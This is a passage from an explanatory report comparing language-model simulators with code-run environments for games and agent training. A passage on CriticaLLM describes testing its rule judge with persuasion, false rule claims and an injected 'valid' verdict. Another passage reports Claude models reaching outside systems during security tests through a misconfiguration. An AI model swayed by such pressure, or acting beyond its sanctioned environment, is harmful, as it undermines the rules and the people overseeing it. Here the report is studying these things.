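| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 16.8 | 4.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 65% | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66% | 2.9 | 23 |

Even at GPT-5.2's rate, a player who reads 100 replies has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one contradiction. Newer models may well do better. A human narrator got through 100 turns of the *Iron Man* game without a contradiction, so the task is possible.

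The difficult player explains some of the errors. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini also narrated for a cooperative player. The share of games with a fact conflict fell only from 60% to 56%, but those games lasted about twice as long, so the rate of conflicts per 100 replies fell from 2.7 to 1.2.

These narrators had a harder task than the model in a Web World Model, because they decided what happened as well as describing it. No code enforced the fact that the raft was inflated, and the prompt made advancing the plot the narrator's highest priority. A model that only has to describe a settled result should make fewer mistakes. But the benchmark shows that a model can describe facts inaccurately even when they are in its prompt.

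*CriticaLLM*, the game master for tabletop role-playing, is closer to a Web World Model because ordinary code generates its maps, including the chests and enemies, and a language model describes what happens there. Six of the nine experienced players who tried it answered "rather yes" when asked whether the narration failed to match the map. This shows that players notice mismatches even when code generates the map, but nine people are too few to establish an error rate.

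### Invented clues in a detective game

An invented fact can be particularly harmful in a detective story, where the player is supposed to follow up every clue. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, Rahmati and Zhao (2026) had 33 people question a virtual suspect in two versions of a game, for 20 minutes each. The simpler version used a single language model with a long prompt about the case.

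The other version stored the case as a tree of facts in JSON, including the lies the suspect was supposed to tell. One model picked an available fact that suited the player's question, a second expressed it in character, and a third checked whether the reply had conveyed the fact. If it had, the program marked the fact as revealed and unlocked the facts below it in the tree.

Rahmati and Zhao counted a reply as an error if it broke the story's logic, contradicted its facts or introduced a clue that led nowhere. They ignored harmless inventions, such as a hobby or a childhood memory. Errors made up 17.80% of replies in the simple version and 6.27% in the structured one. In one error, the suspect said he had stopped at a 24-hour depot around midnight. The story has no depot, so the player could never check this alibi.

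The structure reduced some errors more than others. Contradictions about the physical setting fell from 15 to 2, and invented alibis from 88 to 13. Invented people, places and other false leads fell only from 42 to 27, and accounted for more than half of the remaining errors. The model no longer had to improvise alibis because the tree could supply them, but the tree couldn't cover every question a player might ask. A Web World Model is likely to have the same weakness, because its language model also has to fill in whatever the code leaves out.

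The two versions also told different stories, and only the structured one showed players a diagram of the clues, which may have encouraged more straightforward questions. The tree may therefore explain only part of the difference in results. The game is also less strict than a Web World Model, because a language model decides when a fact has been revealed, and its mistakes can change the state.

### Players who argue with the rules

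Some players tried to talk the suspect into confessing. In the simple version, 10 of the 33 succeeded. One claimed that the police could track a GPS device that didn't exist in the story, and another pretended to be the suspect's lawyer. In the structured version, nobody got a confession, because the program allowed one only after the player had completed four phases of the investigation. No player found more than three contradictions in the time allowed, so the result shows that the program prevented early confessions, but not that the game can be finished.

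*CriticaLLM* uses a language model to judge whether each typed action is allowed. Its developers tested this judge with 11 kinds of pressure, including begging, flattery and false claims about the rules. In one example, the player says that a manual allows some chests to be opened from two squares away. In another, the player tries to insert the judge's "valid" result into the request. The developers ran ten prompts of each kind 20 times on each of four models, for 2,200 trials per model.

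The judge usually rejected illegitimate moves, but how often it did so depended heavily on the model. Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) allowed them least often, and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) most often. The judge also rejected some legitimate moves. It stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical, and it told a female character not to explore alone but let a male character do so.

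In a Web World Model, one line of code would be enough to compare the player's distance from the chest with the permitted distance, and persuasion can't change the result. A language model might still have to turn the player's sentence into an action. If it turns "My arms are very long, so I open the chest" into `open_chest`, the code can check the distance and refuse. If the model is also allowed to report the distance, the player could again try to persuade it to give a false one.

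### What the remedies cost

A developer can prevent some contradictions by putting more facts in typed fields and having code display them. If the screen for the cellar always includes the line "Door: locked", the player can at least see the truth next to a mistaken description. But the developer has to anticipate every fact that might matter, and a screen with 30 such lines would be tedious to read.

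Fields don't restrict the prose around them. If the developer required the model to list the objects in its scene and permitted only "barrel" and "lamp", the model could list the barrel and still mention a key in the text. Forcing a fact into the prose causes a different problem. In the detective game, the suspect had to mention whichever fact the program had picked, and sometimes volunteered a clue that had little to do with the question. This was the most common complaint about the structured version.

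Another remedy is to check the text against the state before anyone sees it. A search for the word "key" would catch a mention of the brass key, but it would also reject "There is no key in the lock". A search for "open door" would miss a door that "stands ajar". A language model can judge meaning better than a word search, but it requires another request and also makes mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 descriptions, 40 of which contradict the state. A checker catches 30 of the 40 but also rejects a tenth of the 960 good ones. The share of contradictions among the accepted descriptions falls from 4% to about 1.1%. But the checker has rejected 126 descriptions, and 96 of them were fine. (The numbers are invented.)

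Munk, Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models*, estimated how long it would take to regenerate text until it passed a check in a proposed medieval game. Code would update the characters' reputations, and a small language model on the player's own computer would write posters insulting the characters, which is close to the division of work in a Web World Model. GPT-4o judged the posters on seven criteria. One compressed version of the model passed 94.2% of the time, so the program would need about 1.06 attempts per acceptable poster on average (1/0.942). The median time to produce an acceptable poster was 2.5 seconds, but the hardest of the 50 prompts took 6.1 seconds. These times don't include the judging.

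The amount of computation also depends on the judge. One criterion required a poster to follow its instructions, fit the medieval setting and avoid false facts. A human grader passed 95% of the posters on it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 22%. At the model's pass rate, the program would need between four and five attempts per poster on average, most of them to replace text that the human found acceptable. The auditor in NCP-Bench did better, with experts disputing only four of the 100 final results they reviewed. Checking a reply against a list of short facts may be easier than deciding whether a poster suits the Middle Ages, but the benchmark's auditing takes several extra model requests per reply.

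The program can instead make an invented detail true, for example by adding the brass key to the cellar's objects, as with the wrench at the fuel depot. NCP-Bench similarly adds new facts to its ledger. Its instructions allow only lasting facts that the text clearly supports, and warn that what a character says may not be true.

Writing objects the model invents back into the world's state gives the designer less control over the world. If an invented key fits the door, the model has solved the designer's puzzle. A player could also type "I take the key from under the mat" and get a real key because the model accepted the claim. Writing back contradictions is even riskier, because if the door unlocked whenever the text described it as open, the model's text could override the rules.

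*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems that use a language model to add new actions to a story. When a player types something the story's author hadn't planned, the model writes it as a formal action, listing the conditions that must be true beforehand and the facts the action changes. The program carries out the action only if the conditions hold. But the model also writes the conditions, so it could create an action for opening a locked door without requiring a key.

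Clerc and colleagues ran 100 simulated sessions of a *Little Red Riding Hood* story with each system. The player was the hunter, who could ruin the story by killing the wolf too soon. The basic system reached an ending in 52% of sessions. A second system, which invented events to rescue a stuck story, reached one in 80%, but scored 0.27 for letting players do what they proposed, compared with 0.44 for the basic system. In the third, the other characters could invent events too. It scored highest for player freedom, at 0.68, but only 0.04 for keeping to the author's story, compared with 0.47 for the basic system. The story score counts every invented event against the system, even one that suits the story. The researchers didn't measure whether the descriptions contradicted the state, so the results are better evidence of the drawbacks of accepting invented events than of the accuracy of the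 text.

A developer could limit this problem by accepting only invented details that no existing rule uses. The program could save a bell tower as part of a village's description, but reject any new key, money or exit and prompt the model again. The program would still need a way to recognize that "a small brass thing that might fit the lock" is a key.

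## Which keeps better track of an environment, a language model or code?

A developer could avoid disagreements between the text and the code by removing the code. In such a system, called a language-model simulator, the model receives each action and writes what happens next, and its text is the only record of the world. One example is WebWorld, which imitates web pages for agents to practise on. In a code environment, a program executes every change of state, as in an ordinary web application.

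A Web World Model uses code to keep track of the state. Whether that is a good choice depends on how well a language model would do the job instead.

### The case for each

Suppose a player in a cellar pours lamp oil over a barrel and sets it alight. A code environment needs rules for oil, fire and wood, and without them it can only reply "You can't do that". A language-model simulator can describe the barrel burning, smoke filling the room and the locked door beginning to char, even if nobody foresaw the action, because it learned about fire from its training text. It also needs only a few sentences describing the cellar to start.

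Code is more reliable later in the game. If the player comes back for the lamp 20 moves later, a program looks up its value and finds that it is empty, while a language model has to work this out from the transcript and may describe a full lamp. If a program gets the lamp wrong, a developer can replay the moves to find and correct the faulty line, but a language model has no such line.

In their June 2026 survey, Li and colleagues recommend code when the environment has fixed rules that someone can state, as in a card game or a software tool. They recommend a language model when the outcome depends on broad knowledge of the world. They also write that combining a code layer with a language-model layer "remains an underexplored direction". A Web World Model is such a combination, but it handles the burning barrel much as a code environment would. The language model can describe flames, but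 the barrel stays in the list of objects unless a programmer has written a rule for burning or the developer lets the model add one.

In an April 2026 survey, Chu and colleagues distinguish three levels of ability. A predictor gets the next step right. A simulator, in their stricter sense of the word, can chain many steps without breaking the rules of its domain. An evolver also revises itself when new evidence shows that its predictions were wrong. By these definitions, a Web World Model's code is a simulator for the facts it holds, because the thousandth step follows the same rules as the first. It isn't an evolver. AI Alchemy adds reactions during play, but not in response to evidence that the old ones were wrong.

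Language models have more trouble with the step from predictor to simulator.

### Ninety-nine per cent accuracy, in some places

The first two authors of the June survey had already measured how well language models predict environments. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on five text environments:

- **ALFWorld** has household tasks, in which an agent opens drawers and moves objects between rooms.
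- **SciWorld** has simple science experiments.
- **TextWorld** generates text adventures, in which an agent might take a key from a drawer to unlock a door.
- **WebShop** is an imitation online shop, where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description.
- **StableToolBench** consists of requests to a wide variety of software tools, along with the tools' replies.

The researchers recorded 40,000 runs in each of the first three environments, with GPT-4o choosing the actions. They recorded 70,000 runs for WebShop and used 160,000 existing examples for StableToolBench. They then trained two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to read the history of a run and predict the environment's next reply.

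Their main measure is exact match. A prediction counts only if it reproduces the reply word for word and correctly indicates whether the agent has completed the task. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model with the best of seven general-purpose models, which received three examples in the prompt but no special training.

| Environment | Trained small model | Best general-purpose model |
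|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 77.0% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 73.1% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 66.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 49.1% |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | 0% |

The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But the comparison shows how much the small model gained from training on the same environment.

Exact match is a harsh test for StableToolBench, where replies vary widely, so the researchers also report a word-level F1 score. F1 combines precision (P), the share of predicted words that are correct, with recall (R), the share of correct words that the model predicted:

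F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a weather tool returns "Rain expected in Paris tomorrow" and the model predicts "Rain expected in Paris today", four of the five words match. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.8, while exact match is 0. A high F1 can be misleading, since this prediction gets the day wrong. In one passage, Li and colleagues call the 49% on StableToolBench an F1 score, but their table lists it as exact match and gives an F1 of 79%.

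In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. It didn't have to guess what was in a closed drawer, for example, which helps explain the near-perfect results. The model received no such description in TextWorld. The same TextWorld state can also have several correct wordings, so exact match understates the model's accuracy there.

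ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld are also programs. The simulator reached 99% by imitating tens of thousands of runs of a code environment that anyone could have run directly. A simulator would be more useful for a real shop, whose code outsiders can't run, but the results for WebShop are much weaker.

### How small errors add up

An agent's task takes many steps, and WebShop and TextWorld tasks can run to 50. If a simulator is right with probability p at each step, the chance that it makes no mistake in n steps is:

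P(no mistake) = pⁿ

This assumes that p is the same at every step and that the steps are independent, so an earlier mistake does not change the chance of a later one.

| One-step accuracy | 10 steps without a mistake | 50 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99.87% (ALFWorld) | 99% | 94% |
| 98.60% (SciWorld) | 87% | 49% |
| 79.05% (WebShop) | 9.5% | less than 0.001% |

A difference of about one percentage point between ALFWorld and SciWorld becomes a difference of 45 points after 50 steps.

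The independence assumption is probably wrong in two ways. When Li and colleagues measured one-step accuracy, they gave the model the true history each time. In a simulated run, the model reads its own earlier predictions, so one mistake can lead to others. But mistakes are also likely to cluster on difficult actions, such as a new product search, so a run with few searches may have no mistakes. Many mismatches are also harmless differences in wording.

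To find out what happens over whole tasks, the researchers let an agent act in the simulator and then repeated its actions in the real environment. They call the result the consistency ratio:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent acts in the real environment

GPT-4o, for example, completed 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it acted in the real environment. When it acted in the simulator instead, replaying its actions in the real environment completed 16.5% of tasks, or 0.56 times as many.

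The average ratio across seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. WebShop's ratio is low, but much higher than the table of errors suggests. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the average task in WebShop and TextWorld at around ten steps. At 79% accuracy per step, fewer than one run in ten would have no mistakes, so most of the mistakes can't have made the task fail.

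Search results cause many of the simulation errors in WebShop. A simulator has to invent a page of products for each search, and the real shop may not sell them. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This supports a mixed design in which a database holds the products and a language model simulates the rest.

The simulator was also less reliable for weaker agents. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at every TextWorld task inside the simulator, but when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, they worked in only 69% of tasks. When it played the real game from the start, it completed 97%. One likely reason for the gap is that the simulator was trained only on runs by the stronger GPT-4o, which seldom included the odd actions a weaker agent tries. In a SciWorld experiment, the researchers trained one simulator on 4,000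 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the four, had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second.

This weakens the best argument for simulators, which is that a language model can respond to any action, including one nobody programmed. Its responses are less trustworthy when the action is unlike those in its training data. The player who burns the barrel will get a vivid reply from the simulator, but nobody has checked whether it is right.

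### Losing track when several facts change

A simulator can also show the agent the right message while getting the underlying state wrong. *From Word to World* checks only the text the environment returns, but *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) checks the state as well.

Liu and colleagues tested a language model on 400 actions from 167 environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds and one for confirming one-time passwords. For each action, they gave the model the full current state, the action and the code that carries it out. The model had to predict the message the agent would see and list every change to the state. They applied those changes and compared the resulting state with the one produced by running the code. The state counted as correct only if every value matched.

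All seven models got 99% to 100% of states correct when nothing changed, but only 10% to 23% when something did. Turning on the models' reasoning mode raised the second figure to between 19% and 25%. The models include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

A larger set with 100 actions for each number of changes shows how quickly the accuracy falls:

| Changes to the state | Worst model | Best model |
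|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 | 6% | 24% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |

The models partly recovered at seven changes because some actions make the same change many times, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar. The models handled that example well because they only had to continue a pattern. Confirming a one-time password makes only five changes, but it is harder because each change is different. The program marks the password as used, updates the session, records the attempt and so on.

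The password example also shows that the scoring can be unfair. One of the changes was the time of the confirmation, which the program reads from a clock. Qwen3.5 found all five values that had to change but guessed a time about 34 seconds off, so its state counted as wrong. It could not have worked out the right time from the code. But only about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes include values that depend on when the program runs.

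Other mistakes are harder to excuse. An agent submitted three sightings of wildlife, each about 12 days apart, and the real program accepted them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and three other models rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75. In another case, the state in the prompt listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's general knowledge of such systems overrode the facts it was given. The same knowledge also allows a simulator to handle the burning barrel.

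Many of the errors would be invisible to an agent. For four of the seven models, the message was exactly right in 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes. For example, if a simulated shop replies "Order placed" but doesn't reduce the stock, the agent sees nothing wrong until it finds it can buy the last copy of a book twice.

The results don't contradict the 99% in ALFWorld, because the simulator there had trained on the environment it was imitating and had to predict only the visible text. Training helped somewhat in *EnvSimBench*, where a specialized model with 4 billion parameters got 45.3% of all the states right, against 42.3% for the best general-purpose model. The specialized model had never seen the 167 environments during training. With five or more changes, it was still wrong nearly every time.

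Code is clearly better at keeping track of these environments. The models predicted the program's results badly even with the program in their prompts, while an ordinary computer could get them just by running the program. The benchmark can't show which is better in an environment for which nobody has written a program, because its correct answers come from a program.

### Would an agent do the same thing?

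Developers can't expect a simulator to be right about everything, so it matters which mistakes it makes. Huang and colleagues argue that the test should be whether an agent makes the same decision in the simulator as in the real environment.

Their example is a page of search results in WebShop. One simulator reproduces nearly the whole page but leaves out the product the agent is looking for. Another includes that product but leaves out several irrelevant ones. The first page looks more like the original, but only the second lets the agent click on the right product.

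The usual measures give the wrong page a higher score. Real pages had an average F1 score of 0.96 after the researchers removed the target product, but 0.80 after they removed irrelevant content instead. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, made the same mistake, with scores of 0.82 and 0.47 respectively.

Huang and colleagues' own measure uses a fixed language model as a reference agent. They take the action that an agent really chose next and ask how probable the reference agent finds it after reading the real page and after reading the simulated one. The score is:

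R = −|ℓ(predicted) − ℓ(real)|

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the action's probability, averaged over its tokens. A perfect score is 0. As an invented example, suppose the action is a single token with a probability of 0.60 on the real page. If the target product is missing from the simulated page, the probability might fall to 0.01, which gives a score of about −4.1. If only irrelevant products are missing, it might fall to 0.55, for a score of about −0.09. The score also falls if the simulated page makes the right action too obvious, since an agent could then succeed in the simulator and fail in the real shop.

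They used this score to further train the WebShop and TextWorld simulators from *From Word to World*. They then measured how many of the tasks an agent could complete in the real environment it still completed when they replayed its actions from the simulator there. This measure is stricter than the consistency ratio. An agent that completes tasks 1 to 50 in the real environment and tasks 51 to 100 by replay has a consistency ratio of 1, although it completes no task both ways.

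With Qwen3-8B, a small agent, the share of matching tasks in WebShop rose from 0.345 to 0.483. The agent could complete only 29 of the 200 tasks, so this is a rise from 10 tasks to 14. For GPT-5, the share barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.74. The researchers trained each simulator only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The clearest improvement was in false successes. An even smaller agent, Qwen3-0.6B, couldn't complete any of 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game. The original simulator recorded 85 of them as successes, so a developer who tested agents only there would have thought this one could finish more than two-fifths of the games. After the extra training, the simulator recorded 19.

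A drawback of judging a simulator by an agent's behaviour is that the result depends on the agent. If the reference agent never reads customer reviews, the simulator can get every review wrong without losing points, and a better agent that does read them will be misled. When the researchers replaced the reference agent with a model called Ministral, the gain for Qwen3-8B disappeared, but GPT-5's share rose to 0.78.

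An agent's actions in an invented galaxy can't be replayed in a real one. A developer of a Web World Model could still test the language model's description of a planet by giving an agent the code's facts about the planet in one trial and only the description in another. If the agent packs a protective suit in the first trial but not in the second, the description has left out something important.

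### Programs that language models write

Language models now write a lot of code, including code for environments. This weakens the traditional objection to code environments, which is that someone has to write them.

In WorldCoder, an early example from 2024, a language-model agent explores an environment, writes a Python program that predicts what its actions do, and corrects the program as it learns more. The program, not the language model, simulates the environment.

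*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model only recordings of agents' actions in an environment and the observations that followed. The model never saw the environment's code or hidden state. It had to write a program that tracks what is probably true, such as which drawers are open and what is in them, and predicts the next observation.

The system first selects up to 60 examples that include both successes and failures of each kind of action, because examples with only unlocked doors don't show that doors can be locked. The language model writes a first version of the program, and the system runs it on recordings the model wasn't given when writing it. Wherever the prediction is wrong, the system records what the program predicted and what happened. It sends the model a summary of the errors along with 16 of the most serious ones, and the model writes a corrected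 program. The system accepts the new version only if it does better on the whole set of recordings, so it rejects a repair that fixes one case but breaks several others.

In one of the environments, a maze, an early program lost the record of which walls were visible whenever a wall blocked the agent's move. The replay revealed the error, and the model fixed the code that caused it. A trained simulator is hard to repair this way because no single part of it contains the rule about walls.

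Writing and repairing a program took an average of 17 to 28 language model calls per environment, depending on the model. The finished program then made predictions without calling a language model.

Bai and colleagues tested the programs by having an agent use them to look one step ahead before choosing an action. On average over seven environments, the agent succeeded in 76.4% of tasks with PatchWorld's programs, 75.7% with a language model making the predictions, and 64.4% with programs written by WorldCoder's method. The language model used about 64,000 tokens per task for its predictions, while PatchWorld's programs used none.

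These figures support the claim that a program can replace a language model as the predictor, but they don't show that looking ahead helps. An agent that only reacted to each observation scored 74.4%, slightly below the agent with PatchWorld, and the difference comes from the maze environment. All the maze scores are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six mazes. Without the maze environment, the reacting agent averages 72.9% and the agent with PatchWorld 72.4%. In ALFWorld, looking ahead with PatchWorld lowered the success rate from 17.5% to 6%.

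The most accurate text did not lead to the best decisions either. A simulator trained in the same way as those in *From Word to World* had by far the highest F1 score, 0.85, against 0.57 for PatchWorld. But the agent that used it succeeded in only 63.5% of tasks. In WebShop, that agent bought the right product less than half as often as the agent that didn't look ahead. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that resemblance is the wrong thing to measure.

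After the repairs, more than half of the remaining errors in PatchWorld's programs were in how they phrased observations. Bai and colleagues could improve the phrasing by adding a table of remembered sentences. A Web World Model instead leaves the phrasing to a language model, and these results support dividing the work that way.

So the objection that someone must write the code is weaker than it was, but it still partly holds. PatchWorld needs recordings of an environment that already exists. An invented galaxy has none, so a developer has to decide the rules and check that the generated program follows them. Li and colleagues' survey describes several automatic checks. EnvScaler, which produced the environments used in *EnvSimBench*, has one agent try unusual cases and another inspect the resulting changes to the state. But each system has its own checks, and the survey finds no common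 standard for what makes a generated environment correct.

Even a finished program will reject the burning barrel if neither the recordings nor the language model provided a rule for it.

### Worlds made of pictures

A generated video world has the same problem as a text simulator, but the problem is easier to see. If its only record of a castle is the images it has already generated, it has to infer from them what the castle should look like when a visitor returns.

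It is hard to say exactly how long the newest of these worlds stay consistent. Genie 3's developers spoke only of "minutes", and Google acknowledges that Genie 4 can still drift, but that doesn't establish how soon a visitor would notice. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) write in *Code World Model* that video models typically train on clips of less than a minute. Some systems can keep a generated world consistent for longer than that by storing earlier views and retrieving them when a place reappears, but this doesn't help with events that nobody saw.

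Chen and colleagues give the example of a player who assassinates the ruler of a city and leaves. The succession, the city's trade and the loyalties of its inhabitants should all change while the player is away. No picture shows this happening, so a model that works only from pictures has nothing to remember. Their design therefore keeps the world in code and uses a video model to draw it. (The name is confusing, because other researchers have used "code world model" for language models that predict what a program will do and for game rules written as code.)

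In this design, a coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, decides the consequences of unusual events. After the assassination, it might add rules for street patrols and a struggle over the throne. Ordinary code then applies those rules many times a second, along with routine ones for movement, collisions and damage. The agent has to act again only when something happens that the code doesn't cover. In principle, it could also handle the burning barrel by writing a rule for fire when the player lights it.

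The code next has to specify what the video model should draw. Chen and colleagues found that text alone didn't control movement precisely enough, so the code makes a crude animation, which they call a proxy, in which simple shapes mark the positions of people, objects and the camera. The video model receives the proxy and a written description, and turns the shapes into detailed pictures. The proxy has a quarter of the final video's width and height, so it adds little computation.

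In the notation used earlier for the Web World Model, the two steps are:

φₜ₊₁ = T(φₜ, aₜ)

ψₜ₊₁ ~ G(ψₜ, φₜ₊₁)

T is the coding agent and the code working together, and G is the video model. As in a Web World Model, the facts come first and the presentation follows from them. One difference is that G also receives ψₜ, the earlier pictures. Without them, a character's coat might change colour from one moment to the next. The other difference is that the coding agent in T can rewrite the rules during play.

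The working prototype does much less than this. Chen and colleagues trained an existing video model, MiniMax-H3, on 5.6 hours of play from *Grand Theft Auto V*. To build the worlds, they gave the coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, code from existing games to adapt, because it couldn't yet reliably build complex games from scratch. A person then played in the resulting world of simple shapes, and the video model drew the pictures afterwards from a recording because it was too slow to draw them during play.

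The model also produces video in pieces of 124 frames, or about five seconds. To make a longer video, each new piece starts from the last 34 frames (1.4 seconds) of the previous one, so a minute of video takes 16 pieces. If a character walks out of view for ten seconds, the code still has the right position, but the video model no longer receives the frames that showed the character's face. It has to redraw the face from the written description and a picture of the opening scene, both of which the program sends with every piece. A scar that the video model added by chance will probably be gone when the character returns, unless the coding agent has saved it as a fact.

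The results are finished example videos that, judged by eye, follow the proxies well. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how long a world stays consistent, and none of the examples tests whether a city changes after its ruler dies. The video model can still draw something that the code doesn't contain, such as a tower that the player can see but not climb.

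## Do agents trained in synthetic worlds get better at real tasks?

In six projects published in 2026, researchers had language models learn from code environments or language-model simulators and then tested them elsewhere. Most scores rose, usually by 4 to 16 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about Web World Models, because none of the six projects used one, and Feng and colleagues, who proposed the design, trained no agents. But one of the best results came from worlds that combined a database of invented facts with text from a language model, which is close to a Web World Model.

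### What training needs from an environment

Practising on live websites is slow and risky, and sometimes a developer doesn't even know that a system is live. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. (These were evaluations, not training.)

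Practice on real sites is also expensive, partly because somebody has to check whether the agent succeeded. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one recorded task at $0.15 to $1.00 for earlier collections from real websites, and at $0.04 for websites generated for the paper.

Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a collection of code environments called Agent World Model. At each training step, the agent tried 64 tasks, 16 times each. Its choices are partly random, so the 16 attempts at a task turn out differently. The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

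A = (R − R̄) / σ

R is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

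An environment for this kind of training therefore needs tasks that the agent can complete some of the time. It has to reset to exactly the same state before each attempt, or the agent may get credit for an easier start. It has to run 64 × 16 = 1,024 copies at once without one affecting another. It also needs a reliable test of success, because a wrong reward trains the agent to repeat a mistake.

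### Practising in code

Agent World Model has 1,000 environments that imitate services such as online shops, social networks and travel sites. GPT-5 generates each one from a short description of the service. It first writes ten tasks that a user might want done and designs a database to support them. It then adds sample records and writes the tools that the agent will use, 35 on average, in about 2,000 lines of code. If the code crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again. Generating 100 environments costs about $57.

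To test for success, code compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. If the task were to cancel order 118, that order's status should change from "paid" to "cancelled" and the other orders should stay the same. A language model then makes the final decision, using the comparison and a record of what the agent did, because generated environments have faults. When GPT-5.1 inspected 100 of them, it found at least one bug in 74, though a bug may affect only a few tools or unusual inputs.

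The check that combined code and a language model worked best. After training with it, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, scored 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of tool use. The model scored 60.0 after training with the code check alone and 55.5 with the language model check alone.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same agent with the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 simulating the environment. This is the most direct comparison between training in an environment run by code and training in one simulated by a language model. They tested the agents on BFCLv3; on τ²-bench, which consists of customer-service conversations; and on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers.

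| How Qwen3-8B trained | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 as simulator | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
| EnvScaler's code environments | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Code beat the simulator on all three tests. The percentages imply that the gain on MCP-Universe was only eight tasks, with the agent solving 20 of 179 instead of 12. The gap was smaller on two of the tests with a larger agent, Qwen3-14B, which scored 67.7 with the simulator and 70.2 with code on BFCLv3, and 10.6 and 12.3 on MCP-Universe.

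The third row of the table refers to a rival collection of 191 code environments. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) kept an environment only if it passed at least 85 of 100 trials, some of which contained deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. For each task, a language model wrote several small functions that check the final state. The reward is the share of these checks that pass, so an agent that passes three of four gets 0.75.

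Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first to imitate recordings of a larger model and then by reinforcement learning. In their own tests, its score rose from 28.9 to 41.9 on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, from 38.2 to 44.8 on Tau-Bench and from 60.0 to 72.5 on ACEBench-Agent. With reinforcement learning alone, the scores rose only to 37.6, 42.3 and 63.1.

These gains seem to conflict with EnvScaler's poor BFCLv3 result in the table. The full test also includes short, single requests, and the score on one group of these fell from 59.6 to 33.7. The two teams' test procedures also differ. On the multi-turn part, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 28.9 in one paper and 43.9 in the other, a bigger difference than EnvScaler's gain. Wang and colleagues ran the tests through the type of tool interface used in their own environments, which may have disadvantaged EnvScaler's agent. Gains measured within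 one paper are therefore much more informative than scores compared across papers.

### Websites with a known solution

AutoWebWorld avoids the problem of judging success by working out the solution before writing the task. Its 29 websites are finite-state machines, meaning that each has an explicit list of states and rules for moving between them. A state consists of the current page and a few variables, such as the search text and the contents of the shopping cart. Each action has a precondition. If it isn't met, nothing changes:

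T(s, a) = s if pre(s, a) = 0

Here s is the state, a is the action, T gives the next state, and pre is 1 if the precondition holds and 0 otherwise. For "Add to cart", the precondition might be that the shopper has chosen a size and a colour.

A program explores all paths of one action, then all paths of two, and so on, until it reaches a goal such as a completed order. It replays each path in a browser and discards any that fail, for example because a button is missing. A language model then writes a task to match the path. The program can read the state at every step, so it can check whether the order went through without relying on a guess from a person or language model. This process produced 11,663 recordings for about $450.

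Wu and colleagues used about 16,000 steps and click-location examples from these recordings to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots. Its success rate on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, rose from 5.6% to 27.4%. That is the largest gain in the six projects, but the test covered only the nine most stable sites and allowed 15 actions per task. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, scored just 5.5%, which suggests that scores depend heavily on how well a model handles the test's particular format.

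The scaling results fit that explanation. Training on only 256 examples raised the agent's score to 17.6%, which was more than half of the total gain. The agent may have been learning how to operate the browser at all from those examples. The improvement from 17.6% to 27.4% took another 16,000 examples, and this later improvement is probably a better guide to what more practice would add.

### Practising in a simulator

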